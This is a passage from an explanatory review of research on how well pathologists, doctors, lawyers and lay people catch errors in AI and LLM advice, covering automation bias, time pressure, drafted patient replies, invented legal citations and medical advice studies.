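The time limit seemed to make these errors larger. The 19 wrong estimates made without a limit were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points, and the 19 made with a limit were off by 27.8. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but they didn't test this difference statistically. The errors varied so much in size that an eight-point gap between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance.

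There is better evidence about reliance, which the researchers measured with the version of the weight of advice that stays between 0 and 1. The average rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one, a statistically significant difference. If an expert's first estimate was 20% and the AI system predicted 40%, these averages would give final estimates of about 29.6% and 30.8%. A shift of about one percentage point will rarely move an estimate across the 25% threshold that the researchers used to count overturned judgements, which may be why that count didn't change. Each step up between the four experience groups, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a fall in reliance of 0.06, about the same size as the difference between having a time limit and not having one.

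Some of the increase may not be reliance. Without AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and 15.3 with one. If hurried first estimates are more erratic, second estimates will tend to be further from them, and the formula counts that distance as reliance even when an expert has ignored the AI system.

The AI system made the estimates more accurate on average, but its advice moved experts to the wrong side of the threshold more often than to the correct side. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the experiment, lists 38 moves to the wrong side and 29 to the correct side.

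### Advice that repeats the person's own mistake

The 7% leaves out cases in which an expert was wrong from the start and the AI system made a similar mistake. In a companion paper, Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI prediction, using only cases in which the first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points. When the prediction was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the prediction had a weight of 0.60 and the first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the prediction was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47 respectively. Experts were also more confident when the AI system made a similar mistake (3.87 on a five-point scale, against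 3.24). The weights are somewhat uncertain, because it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers a person followed.

The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but concluded that it weakened it. They based this on how much of the gap between the AI prediction and an expert's first estimate remained at the end. For every 10 points of initial disagreement, about 6.5 points remained without a time limit and 5.6 with one. But the same result would also occur if hurried experts moved further towards all advice, whether or not it was close to their first estimate. To show that time pressure reduced the bias, the researchers would have had to compare the weight experts gave to similar and dissimilar predictions with and without the limit, and they did not report that comparison.

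False confirmation may matter more for error detection than the 7% figure suggests. The companion paper describes a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong judgement that an AI system had confirmed, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors in the study. The study doesn't show how many of those errors the doctors would have corrected without the AI system.

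### Does time pressure make people rely on advice more or less?

Earlier experiments produced conflicting results on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice, Hughes and colleagues (2008), *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains under Time Pressure*, as evidence that people rely on automation more when time is short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, as evidence that they rely on it less. Results for anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls a later judgement towards it, are also mixed. According to Rosbach and colleagues, time limits increased anchoring on AI predictions when people forecast students' performance, but had no significant effect on anchoring when consumers judged prices.

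The cost-benefit account could explain both results. A time limit should increase reliance on advice if it makes a person's own judgement harder but leaves the advice easy to use. It should reduce reliance if using the advice takes time needed for the task. The increase in the pathologists' reliance fits this explanation, because they could read a predicted percentage at a glance but had to study the image to estimate the share of tumour cells themselves. This remains a hypothesis because the pathology experiment didn't vary how long the advice took to read.

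An LLM's answer takes longer to read than a percentage. A pharmacist in a hurry who remembers that clarithromycin and simvastatin shouldn't be taken together might ignore a five-sentence answer, and be right to do so. A patient who doesn't know this can't use his own judgement instead. The same time limit could therefore make the pharmacist rely less on the LLM and the patient rely on it more.

### Harder pictures and more wrong advice followed

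The largest effect comes from *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024), in which people identified objects such as boats, birds and chairs in noisy pictures. Participants had six seconds to choose one of four labels, then saw the picture again with an AI system's suggestion and chose again. The system was right 80% of the time. In one of the two sessions, each suggestion came with a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced it.

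The researchers varied difficulty by choosing easy, medium and hard pictures. They also measured each participant's mental effort during the first choice with EEG, and used an algorithm to sort the choices into high and low workload. The sorting matched the difficulty labels for 79% of the hard and easy pictures. The researchers based their main comparison on measured workload because a picture that is hard for one person may be easy for another. This is reasonable, but it makes the comparison partly correlational.

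The final analysis included 34 people. When their workload was high, their relative self-reliance (RSR) was much lower, with the odds of resisting a wrong suggestion about a tenth of those at low workload. Their use of correct suggestions didn't change reliably, so they weren't simply accepting everything. At low workload, people and the AI system together were more accurate than either alone, but at high workload, people with AI help were less accurate than the system alone. The heatmaps made no significant difference to reliance at either level.

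Some of the fall in RSR may come from the way Zhang and colleagues calculated it. With four labels to choose from, a person and the AI system can both be wrong in different ways. If the person then switched to the system's wrong label, the researchers counted this as overreliance. If she kept her own wrong label, they left the case out. This lowers RSR for hard pictures, where more first answers are wrong, even if people are no more willing to switch. Here is an invented example in which people keep their first answer 80% of the time:

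| 100 wrong suggestions that differ from the first answer | Easy pictures | Hard pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 90 | 40 |
| Kept a right answer | 72 | 32 |
| Switched from a right answer to the wrong suggestion | 18 | 8 |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the wrong suggestion | 2 | 12 |
| RSR | 72 / 92 = 78% | 32 / 52 = 62% |

In this example the odds of resisting fall by a little over half, while Zhang and colleagues found a fall of about nine tenths, so the calculation could explain part of their result, but probably not all of it.

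High effort can mean different things, which could explain why the picture study appears to contradict the prescribing experiment, in which students who missed errors reported a lower load. In the picture study, high effort occurred mostly with pictures that were hard to make out, where people had little evidence to set against a wrong suggestion. In the prescribing experiment, the evidence was always available in the drug reference, but students had to make an effort to find it. A reader who works hard on an LLM's answer may be checking it well or struggling with a question she can't answer.

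### Complexity, interruption and time pressure

"Complexity" covers several changes that may affect error detection differently. The complex prescribing cases had more things to check, but looking up each medicine was no harder. In Bailey and Scerbo's monitoring experiment, which Lyell and colleagues contrast with their own, each check became harder. The simpler displays were gauges with marked danger zones. The complex display showed only numbers, and people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. They detected fewer problems with it. In the picture study, noise removed some of the evidence.

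These differences suggest that people cope better with additional easy checks than with checks that are harder or inconclusive, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Adding three true sentences about the landlord's other duties to the deposit answer would give the tenant more to check. Asking her to find the 10-day limit in a statute instead of on the government's page would make a single check harder. If the law were unsettled, more effort might not resolve her doubt.

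An interruption takes up working memory for a while and can make people forget what they were doing. Written advice helps somewhat, because a patient who loses track of the simvastatin answer can reread the second sentence. It helps less if someone interrupts him just as he is about to phone the pharmacist, since nothing in the answer will remind him to call. The prescribing experiment interrupted students who had already opened the drug reference, so it couldn't show whether interruptions stop people from starting to check.

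A time limit can prevent checking altogether. The pathologists had nothing to look up, so a time limit could only shorten their examination of the image. The tenant has to open another page to check the answer. If an experiment gave her 20 seconds to judge it, she would probably miss the error even if she had ample working memory, and the result would measure her access to the rule more than her mental load.

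## How well do doctors and lawyers catch errors in LLM answers?

An LLM's answer comes in full sentences, so it takes longer to read than a prescribing alert, a percentage or a picture label. A doctor or lawyer can also send the text on under their own name, so an error they miss may reach a patient or a judge. In two experiments, doctors were given LLM text with planted errors and missed many of them. Neither experiment varied mental load, so they can't show whether a heavier load caused the misses.

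### Faulty drafts of replies to patients

Many clinics let patients send messages to their doctors online, and some now use LLMs to draft the replies. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and his colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area each read 18 patient messages with an AI-generated draft reply, and could edit the draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

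- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the possible ketoacidosis. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

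Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text and left the error in. They may have improved the tone or added a greeting. Editing a draft therefore doesn't mean that a doctor checked its medical content.

The four errors called for different checks. A doctor who didn't know the current vaccination guidance had to look it up to confirm that the draft's advice was out of date. The signs of a blood clot and of ketoacidosis were in the patients' messages, and a primary care doctor should know what they mean. Most doctors missed these two errors as well, which suggests that looking things up wasn't the main obstacle and that some doctors had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it to the draft. This is only weak evidence, because there was just one draft for each error.

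Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, suggest that software could highlight critical passages such as the names of medicines. Highlighting might have exposed the typo, but it is harder to see how it would have helped with the ketoacidosis, which the draft never mentioned.

The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their replies without a draft. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without one, so the two-thirds figure measures how many errors remained after review, not how many the drafts caused. It also covers only the faulty drafts. To calculate sensitivity, the researchers would need to know how often doctors wrongly rejected something in the 14 sound drafts. An edit to a sound draft is not necessarily a false alarm, because the doctor may only prefer a warmer opening.

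### Relief and missed errors in the same doctors

After the session, 16 of the 20 doctors agreed that the drafts had reduced their cognitive workload. Eighteen said they trusted the drafts, and 15 considered them safe to use. Nineteen doctors had sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe.

The survey can't show whether the doctors missed errors because the drafts made the work feel easy and they relaxed. They rated all 18 drafts together, so the relief could have come from the 14 sound ones, even though all the missed errors were in the other four.

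If nearly every doctor felt relieved and nearly every doctor missed an error, the two will occur together even if they are unrelated. A researcher could check whether the 16 relieved doctors missed more errors than the other four, but four is too few for a reliable answer.

Even if the difference were clear, causation could run the other way, because noticing an error creates work, as it may have for the medical students who caught prescribing errors. A doctor who recognises ketoacidosis has to discard the draft, write a new reply and get the child seen urgently. A third factor, such as the draft's fluency, may also explain both the relief and the misses, since a fluent draft may be pleasant to work with and also make a wrong explanation look right.

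The survey didn't separate demand from effort either. A draft lowers the mental load of writing because the doctor no longer has to find the words. On the overload account, this should leave her more working memory for checking, which helps her catch errors. But she may also put less mental effort into the diagnosis because the draft already contains one, and on the under-investment account she should then miss more errors. Sixteen doctors agreed that their workload fell, which is compatible with either account.

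Biro and his colleagues offer several explanations for the missed errors, including that overworked doctors are eager for any relief and that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. Biro and Ratwani add functional fixedness, by which they mean that a doctor who has been given an expected diagnosis finds it harder to think of a less likely one. Earlier human-factors research makes all of these explanations plausible. The experiment didn't test them, because every doctor saw the same proportion of faulty drafts and the researchers didn't vary how tired or busy the doctors were.

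### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran a trial with a comparison group. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), has since appeared in a journal. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate the output critically. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to a control group, which could read ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other 22 could read recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

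Both groups had access to the LLM, so this was not a comparison of doctors with and without AI. Both could also ignore the recommendations and use ordinary medical resources instead. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, a majority in each group. The preprint gives these results:

| Average score | Unaltered advice | Errors planted in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
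|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second row shows scores, not the share of doctors who named the right disease. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned 9 and a wrong one earned none. A doctor who chose a reasonable alternative every time would score 50%. The reasoning score also gave credit for the evidence for and against each diagnosis and for sensible next steps, so a doctor could lose points on it without having been misled about the disease.

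Wrong advice probably had a larger effect than the averages show, because three of the second group's six cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the 14-point average gap implies a gap of about 28 points on the other three. Some doctors never opened the recommendations, which also made the measured effect smaller.

However, as in the mammogram experiment, the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of useful advice. Suppose that doctors working alone would have scored 75% on the three altered cases, and that correct advice raised this to 87% while wrong advice cut it to 59%. The gap would be 28 points, but only 16 of them would be harm from wrong advice. The trial had no group without an LLM, so nobody can divide the real gap this way. It also had no untrained group, so the result shows that 20 hours of training didn't make the doctors immune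 to wrong advice, but not whether the training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that tested a nudge against the bias with 72 similarly trained doctors.

The Qazi trial includes load only as a possible explanation. Its registration lists time constraints, fatigue during long shifts and difficult cases as factors that could worsen automation bias. However, every doctor had the same 75 minutes, and neither registered outcome measures mental load or mental effort. The doctors also had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than most clinicians spend on a patient's message.

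Experiments that plant errors in LLM advice show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often ordinary LLM advice does harm. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, then were given an AI chatbot and could change their rankings. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who did worst at first gained the most, though some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt without help.

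Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that it had influenced them but apparently not whether it had helped. The exercise didn't vary load, but it shows why an average gain is poor reassurance, since 26 students would have ranked the diagnoses better if they had ignored the chatbot.

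### Less writing, more reading

A doctor who starts from an LLM draft writes less but has to read more. Studies in working hospitals show how this affects the time doctors spend and how heavy the workload feels. They provide much less evidence about how well doctors catch errors, because nobody knows in advance which real drafts are wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early five-week pilot in which clinicians used drafts for 20% of their replies. Their average score on a four-item measure of task load fell from 61.31 to 47.26, according to *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*. They spent no less time reading and writing. The drafts may have made replying less tiring without making it faster, or clinicians may have rated the new tool generously.

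Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed each stage of the work at a Dutch university hospital. They analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who saw the LLM's draft beside the patient's message and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of it. The median times, in seconds, were:

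| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, keeping at least 10% | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| From the draft, keeping less than 10% | 54 | 100 | 171 |

(Medians of the stages don't add up to the median total.)

Clinicians who made substantial use of a draft spent 19 seconds longer before they started writing and 14 seconds less on the writing itself, so their total time hardly differed. Their replies were longer, with a median of 54 words compared with 34.

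The 19 seconds give a rough idea of how much checking was possible. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a typical draft of 53 words takes 13 seconds to read. That leaves about six seconds, enough to reread a doubtful sentence but not to find and read a guideline. This estimate may be too harsh, because clinicians could also check while they were writing. Those who chose a blank page may have read the draft first. Clinicians also decided for themselves when to use a draft, so they may have kept drafts mainly for easy questions that needed little checking.

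Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting from a draft may take less mental effort even if it saves no time, but note that they didn't measure this. They also take the varied amount of editing as a sign that clinicians used the system safely. Their data don't show this, because they measured how much text clinicians changed, not whether errors remained in the replies clinicians sent. The doctors in Biro's study often changed a faulty draft without removing the error.

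Other hospitals have found small time savings. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, but notes that reviewing the drafts may cancel it out. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, describe a pilot in which support staff saved 23 seconds per message and clinicians only 3. Clinicians may have saved less because they had more to verify in each draft, or because their messages were harder to answer.

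Some of the edits that clinicians make to LLM drafts have nothing to do with mistakes. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages, and used another LLM to estimate what a clinician would have to add and delete. The best systems reduced the estimated editing by about a quarter. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another reduced it by a similar amount, 24%, so clinicians evidently disagree a good deal about what a reply should contain.

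The same comparison found a difference that matters more for safety. Three small LLMs that the team had not yet adapted to the task asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The LLMs offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and clinicians in 34%. Such drafts give doctors an answer where they would often have asked a question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, and the doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The draft contained no obviously false statement that the doctor could have looked up.

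Despite its title, Dartmouth's article estimated edits and left the measurement of actual editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it.

LLMs seem to save time more dependably when they write consultation notes than when they draft replies. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pools 17 studies that counted the time for review and editing, and finds that AI tools reduced documentation time overall, although the results varied widely. The one study of inbox messages showed no significant change. The difference may be partly because a doctor can check a note against her own memory of the conversation she has just had.

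Biro and Ratwani describe a simulation in which two physicians corrected 44 notes written by AI systems that listen to consultations. The notes contained 127 errors, most often omissions. Correcting a note took nearly four and a half minutes on average, and the physicians rated the difficulty as moderate. Few studies measure perceived effort along with errors, as this one did, but ratings from two people can't show how effort and errors affect each other.

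In another small study, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, eight clinicians who used AI summaries of patients' records rated mental and temporal demand on the NASA-TLX scales. Their average ratings didn't differ significantly from those given before the system was introduced. One respondent said that proofreading "adds some time where I previously did not have this step".

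Wang and Wang warn that a low edit rate may mean that the drafts are good, that the review was superficial or that staff have automation bias. Hospitals are often tempted to use the amount of editing as a sign of quality because their software already records it. To tell the three explanations apart, someone has to audit a sample of the sent messages against the patients' records. This would also count the missed errors, which the time studies don't do.

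### What legal tools get wrong and what lawyers let through

Research on lawyers has a different gap. Plenty of evidence shows that legal LLM tools make errors and that some of these errors reach the courts, but little evidence comes from experiments that asked lawyers to find errors planted by researchers.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve real legal documents before they answer. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained what the researchers called a hallucination, meaning either a false statement about the law or a statement that looked true but cited a real source that didn't support it. The tests date from 2024 and the tools have changed since, so the percentages may not match current error rates. They also don't show how many errors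 a lawyer would miss, because only the researchers read the answers, and they were looking for errors.

Two randomised experiments had law students rather than lawyers work with LLM output. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had students complete legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The LLM made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and another team gave students OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both systems improved the students' work overall. Students with o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those with Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as students with no AI.

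An invented case in finished work is an error that the student failed to remove, so the second experiment gives some evidence about detection. But it can't give a detection rate without the number of invented cases that the tools produced. Suppose that one tool produces 20 invented cases and its users remove 15, while another produces five and its users remove none. Both groups submit five, although the first caught three quarters of the errors and the second caught none. To separate the quality of the tool from the care of the reader, researchers need to know both what the tool produced and what the student submitted. Neither experiment varied mental load, and the time that students took is not an adequate measure of it.

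Lawyers have also missed such errors outside experiments, in court filings. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. This check did not verify the decision because it relied on the same source as the citation. A search in a legal database would have found no such case.

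The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and grows with each new decision. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, so the number of lawyers involved is smaller.

Each entry involving a lawyer shows that at least one professional signed a filing with a false citation. The total can't be turned into a detection rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with LLMs or how many invented cases they caught before filing. The database also includes only errors that a judge or an opponent noticed, and an invented case is much easier to spot than a slight misstatement of a real one. A lawyer who never looked at the citations also differs from Biro's doctors, who looked but missed errors. Lawyers sometimes tell judges that they were under pressure at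 work, but an excuse offered to avoid a penalty is weak evidence about load.

### Checking a citation and checking a patient

Doctors and lawyers verify different things, so mental load could impair their checking at different steps. The table lists the steps for a lawyer checking a case cited in an LLM's answer and for a doctor checking a drafted reply. Like the steps for the two invented answers, these are based on what the work involves, not on measurements.

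| What has to happen | Lawyer | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source | Search a database for the citation | Open the patient's record and, if necessary, a guideline |
| Read it | The relevant passage, sometimes the whole judgment | Medicines, test results and history, as well as the guideline |
| Relate it to the answer | Does the case support the claim, and is it still good law? | Does the general advice suit this patient? |
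| Notice what is missing | A contrary case that the answer leaves out | A symptom or condition that nobody has asked about |
| Rely on a later reader | The opponent and the judge | Perhaps a pharmacist or the patient |

The first step is almost always enough to expose an invented case. It takes about a minute and uses little working memory, so overload is a poor explanation for a brief full of cases that don't exist. More likely, the lawyer didn't search at all, either because he saw no reason to doubt the tool or because he put the job off and ran out of time. The lawyer in *Mata* told the court that he hadn't known ChatGPT could make cases up. On the cost-benefit account, someone who sees no chance of an error has no reason to spend even a minute checking.

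If the LLM misdescribes a real case, a lawyer who searches for the case will find it, which may wrongly reassure him. To find the error, he has to read the judgment with the LLM's claim in mind, separate what the court decided from what it merely discussed, and compare the facts with his client's. Here a heavier load could well make him miss the error even if he tries to find it. Counts of court filings are also worst at capturing this kind of error.

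Doctors seldom have a check as conclusive as searching for a citation. A doctor may learn from a guideline that clarithromycin and simvastatin shouldn't be taken together, but still has to check the record to see whether the patient takes simvastatin, and records can be out of date. If the draft's error is an omission, there may be no sentence to verify. The doctor who asked his patient about pregnancy had to consider explanations other than the draft's, and he needed her answer before he could know whether the draft's was right.

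Lawyers also have opponents who gain from finding their mistakes. The other side may look up every case in a brief, and will tell the judge if one can't be found. A patient who gets a calm reply about a stomach bug has no such incentive and usually doesn't know enough to spot an error, so the doctor who sends the reply may be the last person able to catch it.

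## How well do lay people judge LLM answers to medical and legal questions?

When a patient or a tenant asks an LLM a question directly, no doctor or lawyer reads the answer first. Researchers have run larger experiments with lay people than with professionals, including one with 1,298 participants. But they mostly measured whether people trusted an answer, would act on it or reached the right decision. These measures don't show whether people noticed mistakes in the answer. None of the main experiments varied mental load.

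### How much do people trust these answers?

In a survey by Tina Seabrooke and her colleagues, 45% of participants said they would be likely to use an LLM for legal advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share was 58% for tenancy law and 25% for civil disputes. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, reports that 21% of more than 900 participants had used a chatbot for legal advice, and that the vast majority of those who had done so considered the advice credible and acted on it.

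*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults. Of these, 69.0% trusted LLMs at least somewhat on legal matters and 66.9% on health. Fewer than one in five trusted them very much on either subject, and people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than LLMs. The figures are probably too high for the UK as a whole. People who used LLMs every week had more than three times the odds of trusting them, and about 93% of the sample, which came from an online research platform, had tried an LLM, compared with 58% in an Ipsos poll that Enock and Margetts cite.

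Trust ratings don't show how well people judge an answer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users verify AI-generated legal advice, points out that lay people have to assess the advice's credibility themselves, often without the legal knowledge they need. Some learn of a mistake only in court. According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), judges have sanctioned people representing themselves for citing invented cases.

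### Medical answers that physicians had graded

To find out whether readers notice errors, researchers need to know which answers contain them. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where patients ask physicians questions, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then marked each LLM answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" for accuracy. Shekar and colleagues classed an answer as high accuracy if it had no "no" and at most two "maybes", and as low accuracy if most of its marks were "maybe" or worse. By that standard, 44% of the LLM's answers had low accuracy.

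They recruited 300 people for three experiments. Every participant read ten questions with answers, which came at random from 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy LLM answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the second experiment, 96 participants judged the answers without knowing who had written them:

| Average judgement | Doctors | LLM, high accuracy | LLM, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
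| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants accepted most answers, including 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and on average they leaned towards following the advice in them. They rated the high-accuracy answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers on validity and trust, and the low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors'.

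Participants called 13% of the low-accuracy answers invalid (hits) and 5% of the high-accuracy ones (false alarms). Treating the whole group as one reader gives a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′ = 0.52) and criterion (c = 1.39). These values suggest that participants could tell the two kinds of answer apart slightly, but rejected an answer only when they were very suspicious of it. A reader with the same sensitivity but no reluctance to reject answers would reject about 60% of the low-accuracy answers and about 40% of the high-accuracy ones. It is uncertain whether participants could tell the answers apart at all, because Shekar and colleagues do not report the difference between 13% and 5% as significant.

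An answer that physicians rated with one "yes" and three "maybes" also counted as "low accuracy", although none of them had called it inaccurate. The physicians knew that an LLM had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. In an additional test, physicians who knew the source rated the LLM's answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while the ratings of six others who didn't know the source showed no significant difference. Some participants who called a low-accuracy answer valid may therefore have been right.

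One of the questions shows why an answer can be hard for a lay reader to judge. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor replied that it wouldn't, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in one cautious sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That sentence is easy to read and contradicts nothing in the surrounding text, so a reader has to know what the condition is, or look it up, to find fault with it.

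Shekar and colleagues neither varied nor measured load; their closest measure was participants' rating of understanding. Participants found the LLM's answers easier to understand than the doctors', although the texts didn't differ significantly in length or on a readability formula. They found the low-accuracy answers almost as easy to understand as the high-accuracy ones, so ease of understanding was almost no guide to accuracy.

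GPT-3 is several generations old, and the 44% figure doesn't indicate how often current LLMs go wrong. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings about people's reactions should still apply, since newer LLMs can also produce convincing but false information. That is plausible, but GPT-3's answers averaged only about 40 words. A longer answer contains more claims to check, and may also give readers more information to check them against. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients. People who have the symptoms may read more carefully or want reassurance more.

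Researchers don't always ask lay people to judge accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three LLMs' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. The physicians had to flag invented facts, while the lay people only rated how trustworthy the answers were and how easy they were to understand and act on. These ratings can't show whether lay people would have noticed what the physicians flagged.

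### Missing facts and misjudged replies

Shekar's participants read answers that had already been written. Someone who consults an LLM at home also has to describe the problem, and a mistake in the description can lead to a bad decision even if they make no mistake in judging the answer. For example, if the man on simvastatin asks whether clarithromycin is safe but forgets to mention his other drug, the LLM may give an answer that is correct for most people but dangerous for him.

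In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues collected data that help separate the two kinds of failure. They gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they considered relevant.

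The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs. They report how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage:

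| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM names one when it gets the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The LLM names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using LLMs. The LLMs alone were right about the course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, while people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

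The figures fall by 18 to 32 percentage points between the first and second rows, before the participant has a correct suggestion to judge. Participants often left out facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The LLMs also contributed to the drop, for instance by giving too much weight to a minor detail such as a mention of Saudi Arabia.

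The difference between the second and third rows reflects conversations in which the LLM named a relevant condition but the participant's final answer didn't include one. In every group, this happened in at least 47% of the conversations in which the LLM had named a relevant condition. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

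Even this is an imperfect measure of error detection. A participant may have named a condition from her own knowledge, or seen the right one and not written it down. The scoring also ignored false beliefs, since one correct condition was enough however many wrong ones the participant also listed. Ignoring a correct suggestion is also a different mistake from accepting a false one. For the course of action, the LLMs alone were wrong so often that someone who departed from their advice could easily be right. To calculate a detection rate, the researchers would have needed to record what the LLM advised in each conversation and whether the participant followed it when it was wrong.

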